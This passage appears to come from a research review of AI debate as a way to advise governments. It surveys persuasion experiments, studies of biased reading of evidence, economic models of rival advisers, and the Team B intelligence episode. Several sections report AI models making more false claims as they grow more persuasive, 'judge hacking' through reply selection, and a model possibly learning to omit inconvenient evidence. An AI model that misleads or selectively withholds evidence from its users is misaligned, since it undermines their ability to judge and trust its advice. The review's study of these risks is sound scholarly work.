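A shared bias could also make the advocate for one side more persuasive than its opponent. In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate each question, with each model arguing both sides. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had originally preferred. If a model leans toward raising the pension age, the copy that argues for raising it may win more often for that reason alone.

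The researchers interpret this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a model that argues against its own view is in a sense lying. But a model can sincerely hold a mistaken view, so the result is weak support for debate as a way to find the truth. A simpler explanation is that models won more often with their preferred positions because the AI judge already agreed with them. The judge usually stuck to one side of a question, and it may have had much the same opinions as the debaters. A different AI judge, asked to compare single arguments without knowing the models' views, rated the arguments that went against those views as clearer and more relevant. People might react differently from both AI judges.

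### What should carry over to politics

Many political disputes contain factual questions much like those in the experiments. Ministers who argue about pensions often disagree about how many people are still working at 65 or how much a previous reform saved. If debate helps people judge claims about masks and nuclear fusion, it will probably help them with these questions too, and for a judge with w near 1.2 the right figure decides the matter. A debate can also show two ministers that they accept the same figures and differ only about w. More evidence will not settle that disagreement, so they need not commission more reports to resolve it.

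Irving and Askell offer two further reasons for hope. The ability to evaluate arguments may carry over to new subjects even where expertise does not. And a finding that one form of debate works better than another is more likely to hold elsewhere than a finding that debate gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. On this view, the 88 percent accuracy on hidden stories is a poor guide to accuracy on questions about pensions, but the advantage of debate over a single adviser might well persist.

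They also suggest a reason for doubt. Debate may help judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the biases of those below it. They call this threshold only an intuition, and add that it might vary greatly from question to question. If so, a judge who is good enough for questions about alien ships in a story might not be good enough for questions about pensions, where loyalty and self-interest get in the way.

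### Tests that need no answer key, or only a late one

Researchers can detect some bad judgments without knowing the right answer. They can swap which side has the more manipulative style, as Liu and colleagues did with the detective stories, and see how much the style affects the verdicts. The same method would work for a debate about the pension age.

Such a swap also gives a minimum error rate for judges. With the detective stories, a side's share of the verdicts was about 17 points higher when it had the style than when its opponent did, so at least 17 percent of judges would have changed their verdict if the styles had been swapped. If a question has a right answer, each of those judges is wrong in one of the two arrangements, so the error rate averaged over both is at least half that share, or about 9 percent. A small difference would not show that judges are accurate, because someone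 who always votes against raising the pension age would be unaffected by rhetoric but would also learn nothing from any debate.

Irving and Askell suggest a similar test for prejudice. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers responded differently to otherwise identical job applications depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows who should have gotten each job, but most people agree that the name should not matter. Researchers could add a short debate about each applicant and see whether the effect shrinks. To run a similar test on policy, they could tell half of the judges that one party proposed a plan and the other half that the rival party did. If the party's name mattered less after a debate, the debate would have reduced partisan bias, whether or not the plan was good.

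The answers to forecasting questions become known later. Judges could read debates about next year's unemployment rate or the number of people who will retire early, state probabilities and receive a Brier score when the figures come out. Neither the debaters nor the experimenters would know the answers in advance, which is much closer to real policy advice than a debate about a hidden story. Comparing these scores with those of judges who had one adviser or none would show whether debate improves people's forecasts. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more. These results give Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges" of debates.

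Such a study would need about 350 independent verdicts in each group to reliably distinguish 70 percent accuracy from 60 percent. Verdicts on forecasts may not be independent, because a single recession could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Accuracy in forecasting next year also may not carry over to forecasting 2045.

Researchers could test the effect of a judge's interests by using political topics on which experts know the facts and judges do not. One debater might correctly state how many people moved onto disability benefits after another country raised its pension age, while the other gave a false figure. The judges would have campaigned for or against such a change. If debate corrected their errors about as often as it corrects other people's, a political stake would not be a serious obstacle to learning facts.

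Irving and Askell proposed debates of this kind, in which two experts argue before a lay judge, and tried a few informally. They use the answer both experts agree on as an approximate answer key. In an early debate on theoretical computer science, the judge chose the liar after simply misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate about quantum computers, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

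None of these tests shows whether a judge has the right values. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for telling beneficial from harmful AI influence on people's views, but any such standard depends on a judgment about what good influence is. Researchers can at least find out how far a debate about the facts could change a judge's decision, given the judge's values. Before the debate, they could ask each minister whether to raise the pension age if it saves $10 billion, and again if it saves $5 billion. A minister who gives the same answer both times does not need a debate about which figure is right.

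## Experiments in which people hear both sides of a political question

In a 1979 experiment, people who read evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate reported that their views had moved further apart. Later experiments with better measures found that people on both sides usually shift a little in the direction of whatever evidence they read. A single AI speaker can shift opinions much more, but the methods that made AI speakers more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. No published experiment appears to have had two AI speakers argue opposite sides of a contested political question before human listeners, so nobody knows how much an opponent would reduce a single speaker's effect on opinions.

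### What a change of opinion can show

Suppose a voter's support for raising the pension age rises from 40 to 53 on a 100-point scale after a conversation with an AI system. The voter may have learned that the change saves more money than they expected, or may have given in to a fluent speaker, and the 13-point rise would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a voter who stays at 40 may have weighed the arguments carefully or ignored them.

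A change in support is more informative when researchers swap the speakers' sides, as in the test of rhetorical style. If a speaker raises support by 13 points when arguing for the higher age and lowers it by 13 when arguing against it, listeners are responding to whichever side the speaker was assigned, and the change is not evidence that this side is right.

We also learn something when two people read the same evidence and change their views in opposite directions. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose two readers agree that a certain report would be twice as likely if the death penalty deters murder as if it doesn't. A reader who starts out 80 percent sure of deterrence should rise to 89 percent, and one who starts at 20 percent should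 rise to 33. If their views move in opposite directions instead, they must disagree about how to interpret the report, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence they like at face value and pick apart evidence they dislike. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, described the experiment in detail and repeated it.

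Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result and reported any change of view on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read about the method and criticisms of it, rated the study, and again reported any change of view.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than the other study on how well it was conducted. Opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. After reading about both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

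The reports after each stage show when the two groups separated:

| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Same study, after details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Study finding no deterrence, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Same study, after details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When both groups had seen only a result, their views moved in the direction it pointed. Their views diverged only after they read the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the result they disliked. This is worrying for debate, because a debate supplies criticism of nearly every claim. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a process that could explain the divergence. In their two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted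 with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

### Later experiments on the same question

The students had estimated how much their opinions had changed, rather than stating an opinion before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found biased ratings of the evidence. On the death penalty, people also reported changes of opinion that moved the two sides further apart. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate opinions extreme, but not often. They distinguish this from a neutral person forming a moderate opinion, which earlier work had also counted as polarization.

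The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, so Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different numbers of studies for and against deterrence. The 118 people who read one of each responded much like the original students. Supporters rated the study for deterrence 3.2 points better conducted than the study against it, and supporters and opponents again reported that their views had moved in opposite directions.

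The comparison between randomly assigned groups, however, showed that people with moderate initial views moved toward the evidence they read. They raised their belief in deterrence by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale for each study that found deterrence, and lowered it by 0.24 points for each study that found none. People with the most extreme initial views responded similarly, although the effect of studies that found deterrence was too small to distinguish from zero. Conservatives lowered their belief by half a point for each study that found no deterrence.

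Support for the death penalty itself hardly changed. Among the moderates, a favorable study raised it by 0.06 points, which is not significant, and an unfavorable one lowered it by 0.13. A person who thinks executions are wrong in themselves can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them.

Opinions about a policy can move further when the answer is a number. In another experiment, Guess and Coppock asked Democrats, independents and Republicans what the federal minimum wage should be. In all three groups, videos in favor of a higher wage raised the amount and videos against it lowered the amount, by about $0.80 to $1.50 an hour.

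The biased ratings are therefore well supported, but the movement apart probably results largely from asking people how much they have changed. A minister may call the opposing adviser's report poor and still be persuaded by it a little, so asking ministers which adviser was better would be a bad way to find out what they had learned.

People with extreme views may still become more entrenched under some conditions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports signs of this among 336 people who talked with chatbots instructed to argue from a political stance. The evidence comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is more a hypothesis than a result.

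### Strong and weak arguments in competition

The two death penalty studies were designed to be about equally good. In politics, though, one side often has the stronger argument, or at least one that people find stronger. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested what happens in such cases. They asked adults and college students about a plan to limit urban growth, or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally.

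Each argument was a frame, which presented the issue in terms of one consideration. A frame for limiting growth might stress the open space that the plan would protect, and a frame against it might stress the cost of housing. Chong and Druckman first had other people rate possible frames so they could select strong and weak ones for each side. They then varied how many frames participants read, from which side, and how often, and compared these participants with people who read none.

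The strength of a frame mattered more than repetition. Weak frames had little effect even when people read them more than once, and a strong frame generally prevailed over a weak one. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, so opinions stayed close to those of people who had read neither. In some cases a weak frame moved people toward the other side.

These results support competition as a remedy for framing only when the two sides are about equally strong. Some political scientists had hoped it would work because anyone who hears both sides can choose the one that fits their own values. But a leader who cares a lot about hardship could still lean toward raising the pension age if the adviser against it argues badly. A frame counts as "strong" here if people found it convincing, whether or not it is correct.

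### Persuasion by a single AI speaker

Far more people have taken part in experiments with one AI speaker than in any study of debate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

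In the average condition, agreement rose 9.4 points more than in a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than one point. The most effective of eight strategies was an instruction to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive.

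The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded people. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to use information made some more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT less persuasive.

Many of these claims were false. In the 2025 study, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 percent of all claims to be accurate. For GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when researchers told it to use information and 78 percent when they gave it another strategy. Other changes to the models produced these effects:

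| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on past conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | −0.7 points, not significant | −2.5 points |

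The last row suggests that the false claims did not cause the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that they were a by-product of making many claims quickly. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, a model made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. A listener therefore heard about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also more than three times as many true ones. A government that asked an AI adviser to be as convincing as possible could get less truthful advice even if it didn't ask the AI to lie.

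The second row of the table is relevant to judge hacking. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict changes of opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies. Unlike the debate experiments, this method selected arguments based on real people's reactions. It had only a modest effect, and added just 0.6 points for the commercial models.

### AI speakers compared with skilled people

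Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

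| Speaker | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 14 points |

The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. So its advantage apparently came from how much it said. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

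Listeners were almost no help in catching errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human speakers was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections that are a year away, but less so about decisions made soon after the advice, such as when a minister hears an adviser and signs an order the next day.

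### Whether an opposing AI speaker would cancel the effect

The nearest evidence comes from experiments with single chatbots. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or was balanced. Of the people whose chatbot disagreed, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent of those whose chatbot agreed and 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced. Balance seems to have removed most of the pressure to change one's mind, but each group had fewer than 30 people, and a balanced chatbot does not attack its own arguments as an opponent would.

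In another kind of experiment, the listener argues one of the two sides. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who defended their own position against an AI partner softened their stance and viewed their opponents more favorably. Compared with people who wrote an essay alone, their opinions became less polarized by 0.43 standard deviations. Their warmer feelings toward opponents partly faded before the next session. Leaders who argue with a single AI adviser are in much the same position, and these results suggest that they would also soften their stance, though whether they should depends on whether they or the adviser is right.

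If the effects of two opposing speakers simply add up, two equally persuasive AI systems would leave average opinion unchanged. An AI that moves listeners about 14 points, paired with an elite debater who moves them about 8, would still shift opinion about 6 points toward its own side, whichever side that was. The effects may not add up so neatly, but a government that pairs an AI adviser with a human critic should at least hold both to the same length. Most of the debate experiments already do this, which probably removes much of the advantage an AI speaker gets from saying more.

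Even if the effects of the two sides' arguments cancelled out exactly, that would not prove that people had judged well. Average support could stay at 50 because nobody changed their view, or because half of the listeners went up by ten points and the other half went down by ten. Researchers would have to track individuals to distinguish these cases, and test separately whether the listeners now knew more of the relevant facts.

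### Agreement and conflict with the debate experiments

Both kinds of experiment found that a single speaker can change many people's minds. In the study of COVID-19 claims, half of the judges who had started out right switched to the wrong answer after hearing a dishonest consultant. In the 2026 persuasion study, 48 percent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI. The figures measure different things, but they are close enough to suggest that people are not much harder to sway on a question with a known answer when no one argues the other side.

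Long arguments seemed to help in the debates about detective stories, and they helped AI critics win over AI judges. The persuasion studies had similar findings, and they are much better evidence that saying more persuades people.

Findings from the two literatures seem to conflict on whether persuasiveness favors the truth. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led AI judges to more accurate verdicts, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models made more false claims. The conflict arises partly because the studies measured different things. A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate that contains many false statements if the other side exposes the ones that matter. The presence of an opponent probably explains more of the difference, since more persuasive consultants, who argued unopposed, made Khan and colleagues' AI judges less accurate. Verified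 quotations, which the political conversations lacked, may also have helped the debate judges.

People's views also seem much easier to change in the persuasion studies. Written arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, who earned money for accuracy and could check the story themselves. Participants in the 2025 persuasion study received a fixed fee, even if they agreed with a false claim. A rating from 0 to 100 also registers slight shifts that would not change a yes-or-no verdict.

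Researchers could separate these explanations by having AI speakers argue about a checkable part of a political question, such as how much an earlier pension reform saved. Some listeners would hear one speaker and others two, and researchers would offer half of each group a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus alone made people resist false claims, the danger to a leader with a lot at stake would be smaller than the persuasion studies suggest. If people resisted false claims only when they heard a second speaker, a leader's own motivation to be right would be a poor substitute for an opponent.

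## Opposed advisers in government and in court

People have argued opposite sides before judges and rulers for centuries, with far more at stake than the small bonuses in the experiments. This record is the closest we have to field evidence on debate, but it seldom includes a comparison group or a known right answer. Economic theory supports opposed advisers under fairly strict conditions, and experiments on business decisions mostly favor them over a single expert. In 1976, the US government had outside analysts challenge its official estimates of Soviet strength, and most of the best-known panel's claims turned out to be wrong.

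### When competition brings out the evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) uses a mathematical model to examine the common assumption that a decision maker who hears from rival interests will learn everything relevant. In the model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, because the decision maker can verify what they provide. They are much like debaters limited to certified quotations. Whether competition between the parties is necessary or sufficient for the decision maker to learn everything relevant depends largely on what the decision maker already knows.

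Suppose a transport minister wants to buy a ferry, and a shipyard has an official certificate showing how stable its design is. The minister knows that every design has such a certificate, and assumes the worst possible result if the yard doesn't show it. A yard with any better result therefore gains by showing the certificate, so the minister learns the result even without a competing yard. This works because the minister knows which facts exist, knows that the yard wants a sale and draws the right conclusion from its silence.

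A minister who has never heard of stability certificates won't notice that one is missing. An uninformed judge is in the same position, and doesn't meet the condition that the decision maker be well informed about the relevant variables. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for such a decision maker. For example, a second shipyard has no reason to bring up stability if its ferry is just as unstable.

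Competition can make up for the minister's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A company that would rather build a bridge gains from anything that counts against ferries, so it will raise the subject of stability. (Competition can also work if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, since a decision that hurts them gives at least one of them a reason to object.)

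Debate gives the two sides opposed interests by design, which is the best support it gets from the theory. But the theory's argument holds only if the bridge company knows about the stability problem and can prove it. Two copies of one AI model may share a blind spot, and nobody can prove a forecast in advance. In economic models where advisers can misreport evidence but lose something by doing so, the decision maker may learn only part of the truth.

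### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Advisers also have to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) show why two partisans may search for it harder than one neutral investigator looking on both sides.

In a hypothetical example, a minister raises a fuel tax after seeing only evidence for raising it, cuts it after seeing only evidence for cutting it, and leaves it alone after seeing evidence on both sides or neither. A search for evidence on either side succeeds 60 percent of the time.

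Suppose the minister rewards the investigator for reports that lead to a change. An investigator who searches only one side gets the reward 60 percent of the time. Searching both sides takes twice the work and leads to a change only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Rewarding reports that lead to no change is no better, because an investigator who never looked would collect that reward too.

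Two advocates do not have this problem. The advocate for the higher tax always gains by finding evidence for it, because that evidence changes the decision from "leave it alone" to "raise it," or from "cut it" to "leave it alone." The opposing advocate gains in the same way, so both have a reason to search.

The argument assumes that the minister can reward advisers only according to the decision. A minister who can check how thoroughly an investigator worked has less need of two advocates. An AI system can easily search for evidence on both sides, so incomplete searches may be less of a problem. But if its training rewarded recommendations that users act on, it could still learn to leave out evidence that makes a recommendation less decisive.

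### Two ways of running a trial

In an adversarial court, the parties present their own evidence and the judge decides based on it, while in an inquisitorial court the judge investigates. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compares the two procedures in a model of arbitration and finds the adversarial one strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

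A party's silence can be evidence, because parties hide whatever hurts them. Suppose a company and a tax office dispute a bill, and each is equally likely to be right. The company has a 90 percent chance of holding proof of who is right, and the tax office has a 50 percent chance. Each shows its proof only if doing so helps its own case. A neutral investigator would find proof 70 percent of the time, the average of the two.

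| Procedure | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Investigator, who guesses when there is no proof | 85% |
| Opposed parties, with silence counted against the company | 95% |
| Opposed parties, with silence counted against the tax office | 75% |

If neither side offers proof, the judge should rule against the company, which would probably have proof if it were right. The judge is then wrong only when the company is right but has no proof, which happens in 5 percent of cases. A judge who is wrong about which side is better informed does worse than the investigator. If both parties had a 70 percent chance of holding proof, the judge would be right 85 percent of the time, the same as the investigator. So a leader who hears two copies of one AI model with the same documents can't learn which side is right in this way when neither offers proof.

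Shin's theory also predicts that the two procedures will lead to different decisions when the decisive facts stay hidden. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker tested this prediction with data from experimental trials. Such cases matter for debate too, because many of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came after the honest debater had left out important evidence and the judge had to decide what the silence meant.

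The theory does not always favor advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an investigating judge and find that neither system does better in every case. In their model, the adversarial court relies on the most favorable piece of evidence from each party, while the inquisitorial court averages a sample of the evidence.

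Hearing only the most extreme estimates can mislead a minister. Suppose five studies estimate that a tariff would cost 10,000, 12,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 40,000 jobs, an average of 17,600. A minister who hears only the lowest and highest figures and splits the difference will arrive at 25,000. A rebuttal would help if the tariff's defender could explain what was wrong with the 40,000 figure and the minister could follow the explanation.

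### Opposed advice in business decisions

Management researchers have tested two ways of organizing disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan, much as the AI critics attacked solutions to mathematics problems. In dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, which is closer to a debate between two assigned answers.

*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes an experiment that compared both techniques with a report from a staff expert. Participants read about a company and received one of the three kinds of advice, in writing or on video, while others served as a control group. They then wrote alternative strategies and recommendations. Earlier research on the two techniques had produced conflicting results, according to the paper.

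A later summary of the research, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, is more favorable. It reports that, in past studies, both techniques improved a group's performance compared with expert advice that involved no conflict. This comparison is fairer than the one with consultancy in the debate experiments, where the consultant must defend a false answer half of the time. It is also closer to the choice a government faces between hearing its usual adviser alone and adding a critic.

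However, a business case rarely has one right answer, so performance has to mean something like how good a grader thinks the strategy is. Someone who has just heard a plan attacked will probably mention more risks, and graders may reward that whether or not the company would make more money. The results are good evidence that organized criticism makes people consider more, but weaker evidence about whether it leads them to the truth.

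### Multiple advocacy in foreign policy

A president does not have to invent opposing advisers, because departments already disagree. The State Department may want negotiations where the Defense Department wants new weapons. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning these conflicts into a balanced debate, under a system that he called multiple advocacy. It requires the president to do three things:

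1. Make sure that there are advocates for the full range of interesting options.
2. Equalize the resources that advocates need to argue well, or compensate for the differences.
3. Find and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

Without this management, a department could win because it had more staff or easier access to the president. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* calls the system "mixed" because it combines this central control with open disagreement, and can bring in advocates from outside the government if necessary.

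Debate experiments usually give both sides the same model and the same word limit, which meets the second condition better than any cabinet could. They mostly avoid the first condition, because the experimenters choose the two answers the judge will hear. In a real policy debate, someone has to choose which options are argued, and that choice may matter more than anything the advocates say.

Destler (1972) quickly replied in the same journal with *Comment*, which raised objections about the system's "limits and costs." Some costs are easy to see. A president has little time to hear every side, and officials who lose an open argument may be slow to carry out the decision. Whoever keeps the debate balanced also has opinions and can influence the result by deciding what counts as a reasonable option.

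After three decades of further research, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* describes two opposite dangers for presidents: their advisers may conform too much, or conflicts among them may become destructive. It concludes that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in practice. One likely difficulty is that everyone knows the devil's advocate is playing a part, which makes the objections easy to ignore. An AI system instructed to argue against a minister's plan would have the same problem.

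### Team B and the estimates of Soviet strength

In the mid-1970s, the CIA and other US intelligence agencies regularly produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work, thought the estimates understated the threat. In August 1975, its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis." William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

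The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how three panels of outside experts, together known as Team B, examined the same data as the official analysts, or Team A. Two panels dealt with technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B." The two sides drafted their reports separately and then met formally three times.

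The meetings on technical questions involved real give-and-take, and the committee judged that the outsiders had made a constructive contribution. There was little give-and-take on the broader questions about Soviet objectives. Technical disputes are easier to settle with evidence, which fits the pattern in the debate experiments, but the panels also had different members, which could also explain the difference.

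The debate on objectives failed all three of George's conditions. According to the committee, the panel represented only one segment of opinion, so its composition predetermined the outcome. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue against prestigious and articulate opponents. Supervision was loose. The advisory board and the Director of Central Intelligence had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the current estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking old ones. Someone leaked details to the press, where garbled, one-sided accounts appeared.

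#### Whether one-sidedness was a fault

Three senators on the committee added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent within an official estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department did.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members who disagreed with earlier estimates, arguing that the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. A similar exercise in 1962 would have needed skeptics about the "missile gap," the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

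Moynihan has a point, because an advocate is supposed to be one-sided. But a one-sided advocate needs an opponent equally committed to the other side, and Team A was producing a compromise among agencies with a wide range of views. Nobody had the job of arguing that the Soviet Union was less dangerous than the official estimate suggested, so the only pressure on the estimate was to describe a greater threat.

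#### How the claims fared

Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, later compared what the panel on Soviet objectives had claimed with what happened:

| What Team B expected or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | There were 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| More SS-16 mobile missiles than the official draft foresaw | It deployed none |
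| A military buildup that the civilian economy would not slow | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Soviet leaders who might expect enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly | Ten years later, a weakening Soviet Union was calling for radical disarmament |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. The agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines without sound. The panel treated this lack of evidence as ominous, which made its argument impossible to refute.

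His chapter appears in a history published by the CIA, the main target of the criticism, and he plainly dislikes Team B. But the weapons figures are mostly a matter of fact, and he also criticizes the official estimates. In the 1960s, the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so the board had some reason to distrust them. The agencies then overestimated the pace of Soviet modernization every year from 1974 through 1986. From 1978 through 1985, even the lowest figure in their forecasts of Soviet warheads was too high.

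A president who sided with one of the two teams would therefore usually have accepted either a large overestimate or a smaller one. Two opponents can show a judge which of them is more wrong, but not an answer that neither of them argues for. Garthoff writes that the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C."

The panel's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to judge. Pipes (1986) complained in *Team B* that politicians and journalists attacked the panel's motives and never asked whether the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority. Interviews from the end of the Cold War with former senior Soviet defense officials give some support to both sides. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet leaders supported preparations for fighting a nuclear war, as Team B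 said, but recognized that such a war would be a catastrophe. The second finding counts against the idea that they expected to win one.

The exercise also had less influence than its reputation suggests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says the press was incorrect to report that it had completely reversed the official estimate. Garthoff found that some CIA statements became more cautious, but that new evidence explained why later estimates seemed to follow Team B on particular weapons. If he is right, bad advocacy did only limited damage, because the analysts who heard it knew the subject. A leader with no expertise might have been easier to persuade.

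Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical mistakes the panel identified, such as considering each weapons program in isolation, still affect American assessments. An adviser can correctly identify mistakes in an opponent's analysis and still reach the wrong answer, which makes it difficult for a judge to declare one winner.

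#### Judging a procedure by one case

The Senate committee judged only the procedures, without trying to decide which team was right. Malcolm Wallop, the third senator, objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is true. Debate researchers follow the same principle when they score verdicts against an answer key. On this view, the committee could not have known in 1978 whether the exercise had succeeded.

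Even if we knew for certain which side was right, one case could not show whether the procedure works. A procedure that finds the truth 70 percent of the time fails in 3 cases out of 10, and a coin flip fails in 5, so a single failure is only about 1.7 times as likely with a coin flip as with the better procedure. Historians also write mostly about controversial cases, so the famous ones are probably not typical. And nobody knows what the 1976 estimate would have been without Team B.

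A single case is much better at showing how a procedure can fail. Before 1976, a designer might not have considered it a serious flaw to send junior staff to argue against famous professors. The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, but with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. It also wanted estimates to state disagreements openly, along with the assumptions behind them.

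### The same conditions applied to AI advisers

In the South Korean dispute, the president and his opponents published conflicting answers from Gemini. This met one of George's conditions, because both sides had the same assistant and so neither had better resources. But nobody arranged for either set of answers to address the other. The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser to its Council of Ministers is more like the staff expert in the business experiments, unless someone assigns another system to oppose it.

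AI systems make it easy to give opposing advisers equal resources, since a government can give each side the same model, documents and time. They also make it easier to assemble a one-sided panel. The advisory board needed several months and the agreement of the Director of Central Intelligence to assemble a panel of hawks. An official who wants only hawkish criticism of a defense plan can now get it by writing a paragraph of instructions, and the minister who reads the resulting debate may never see those instructions.
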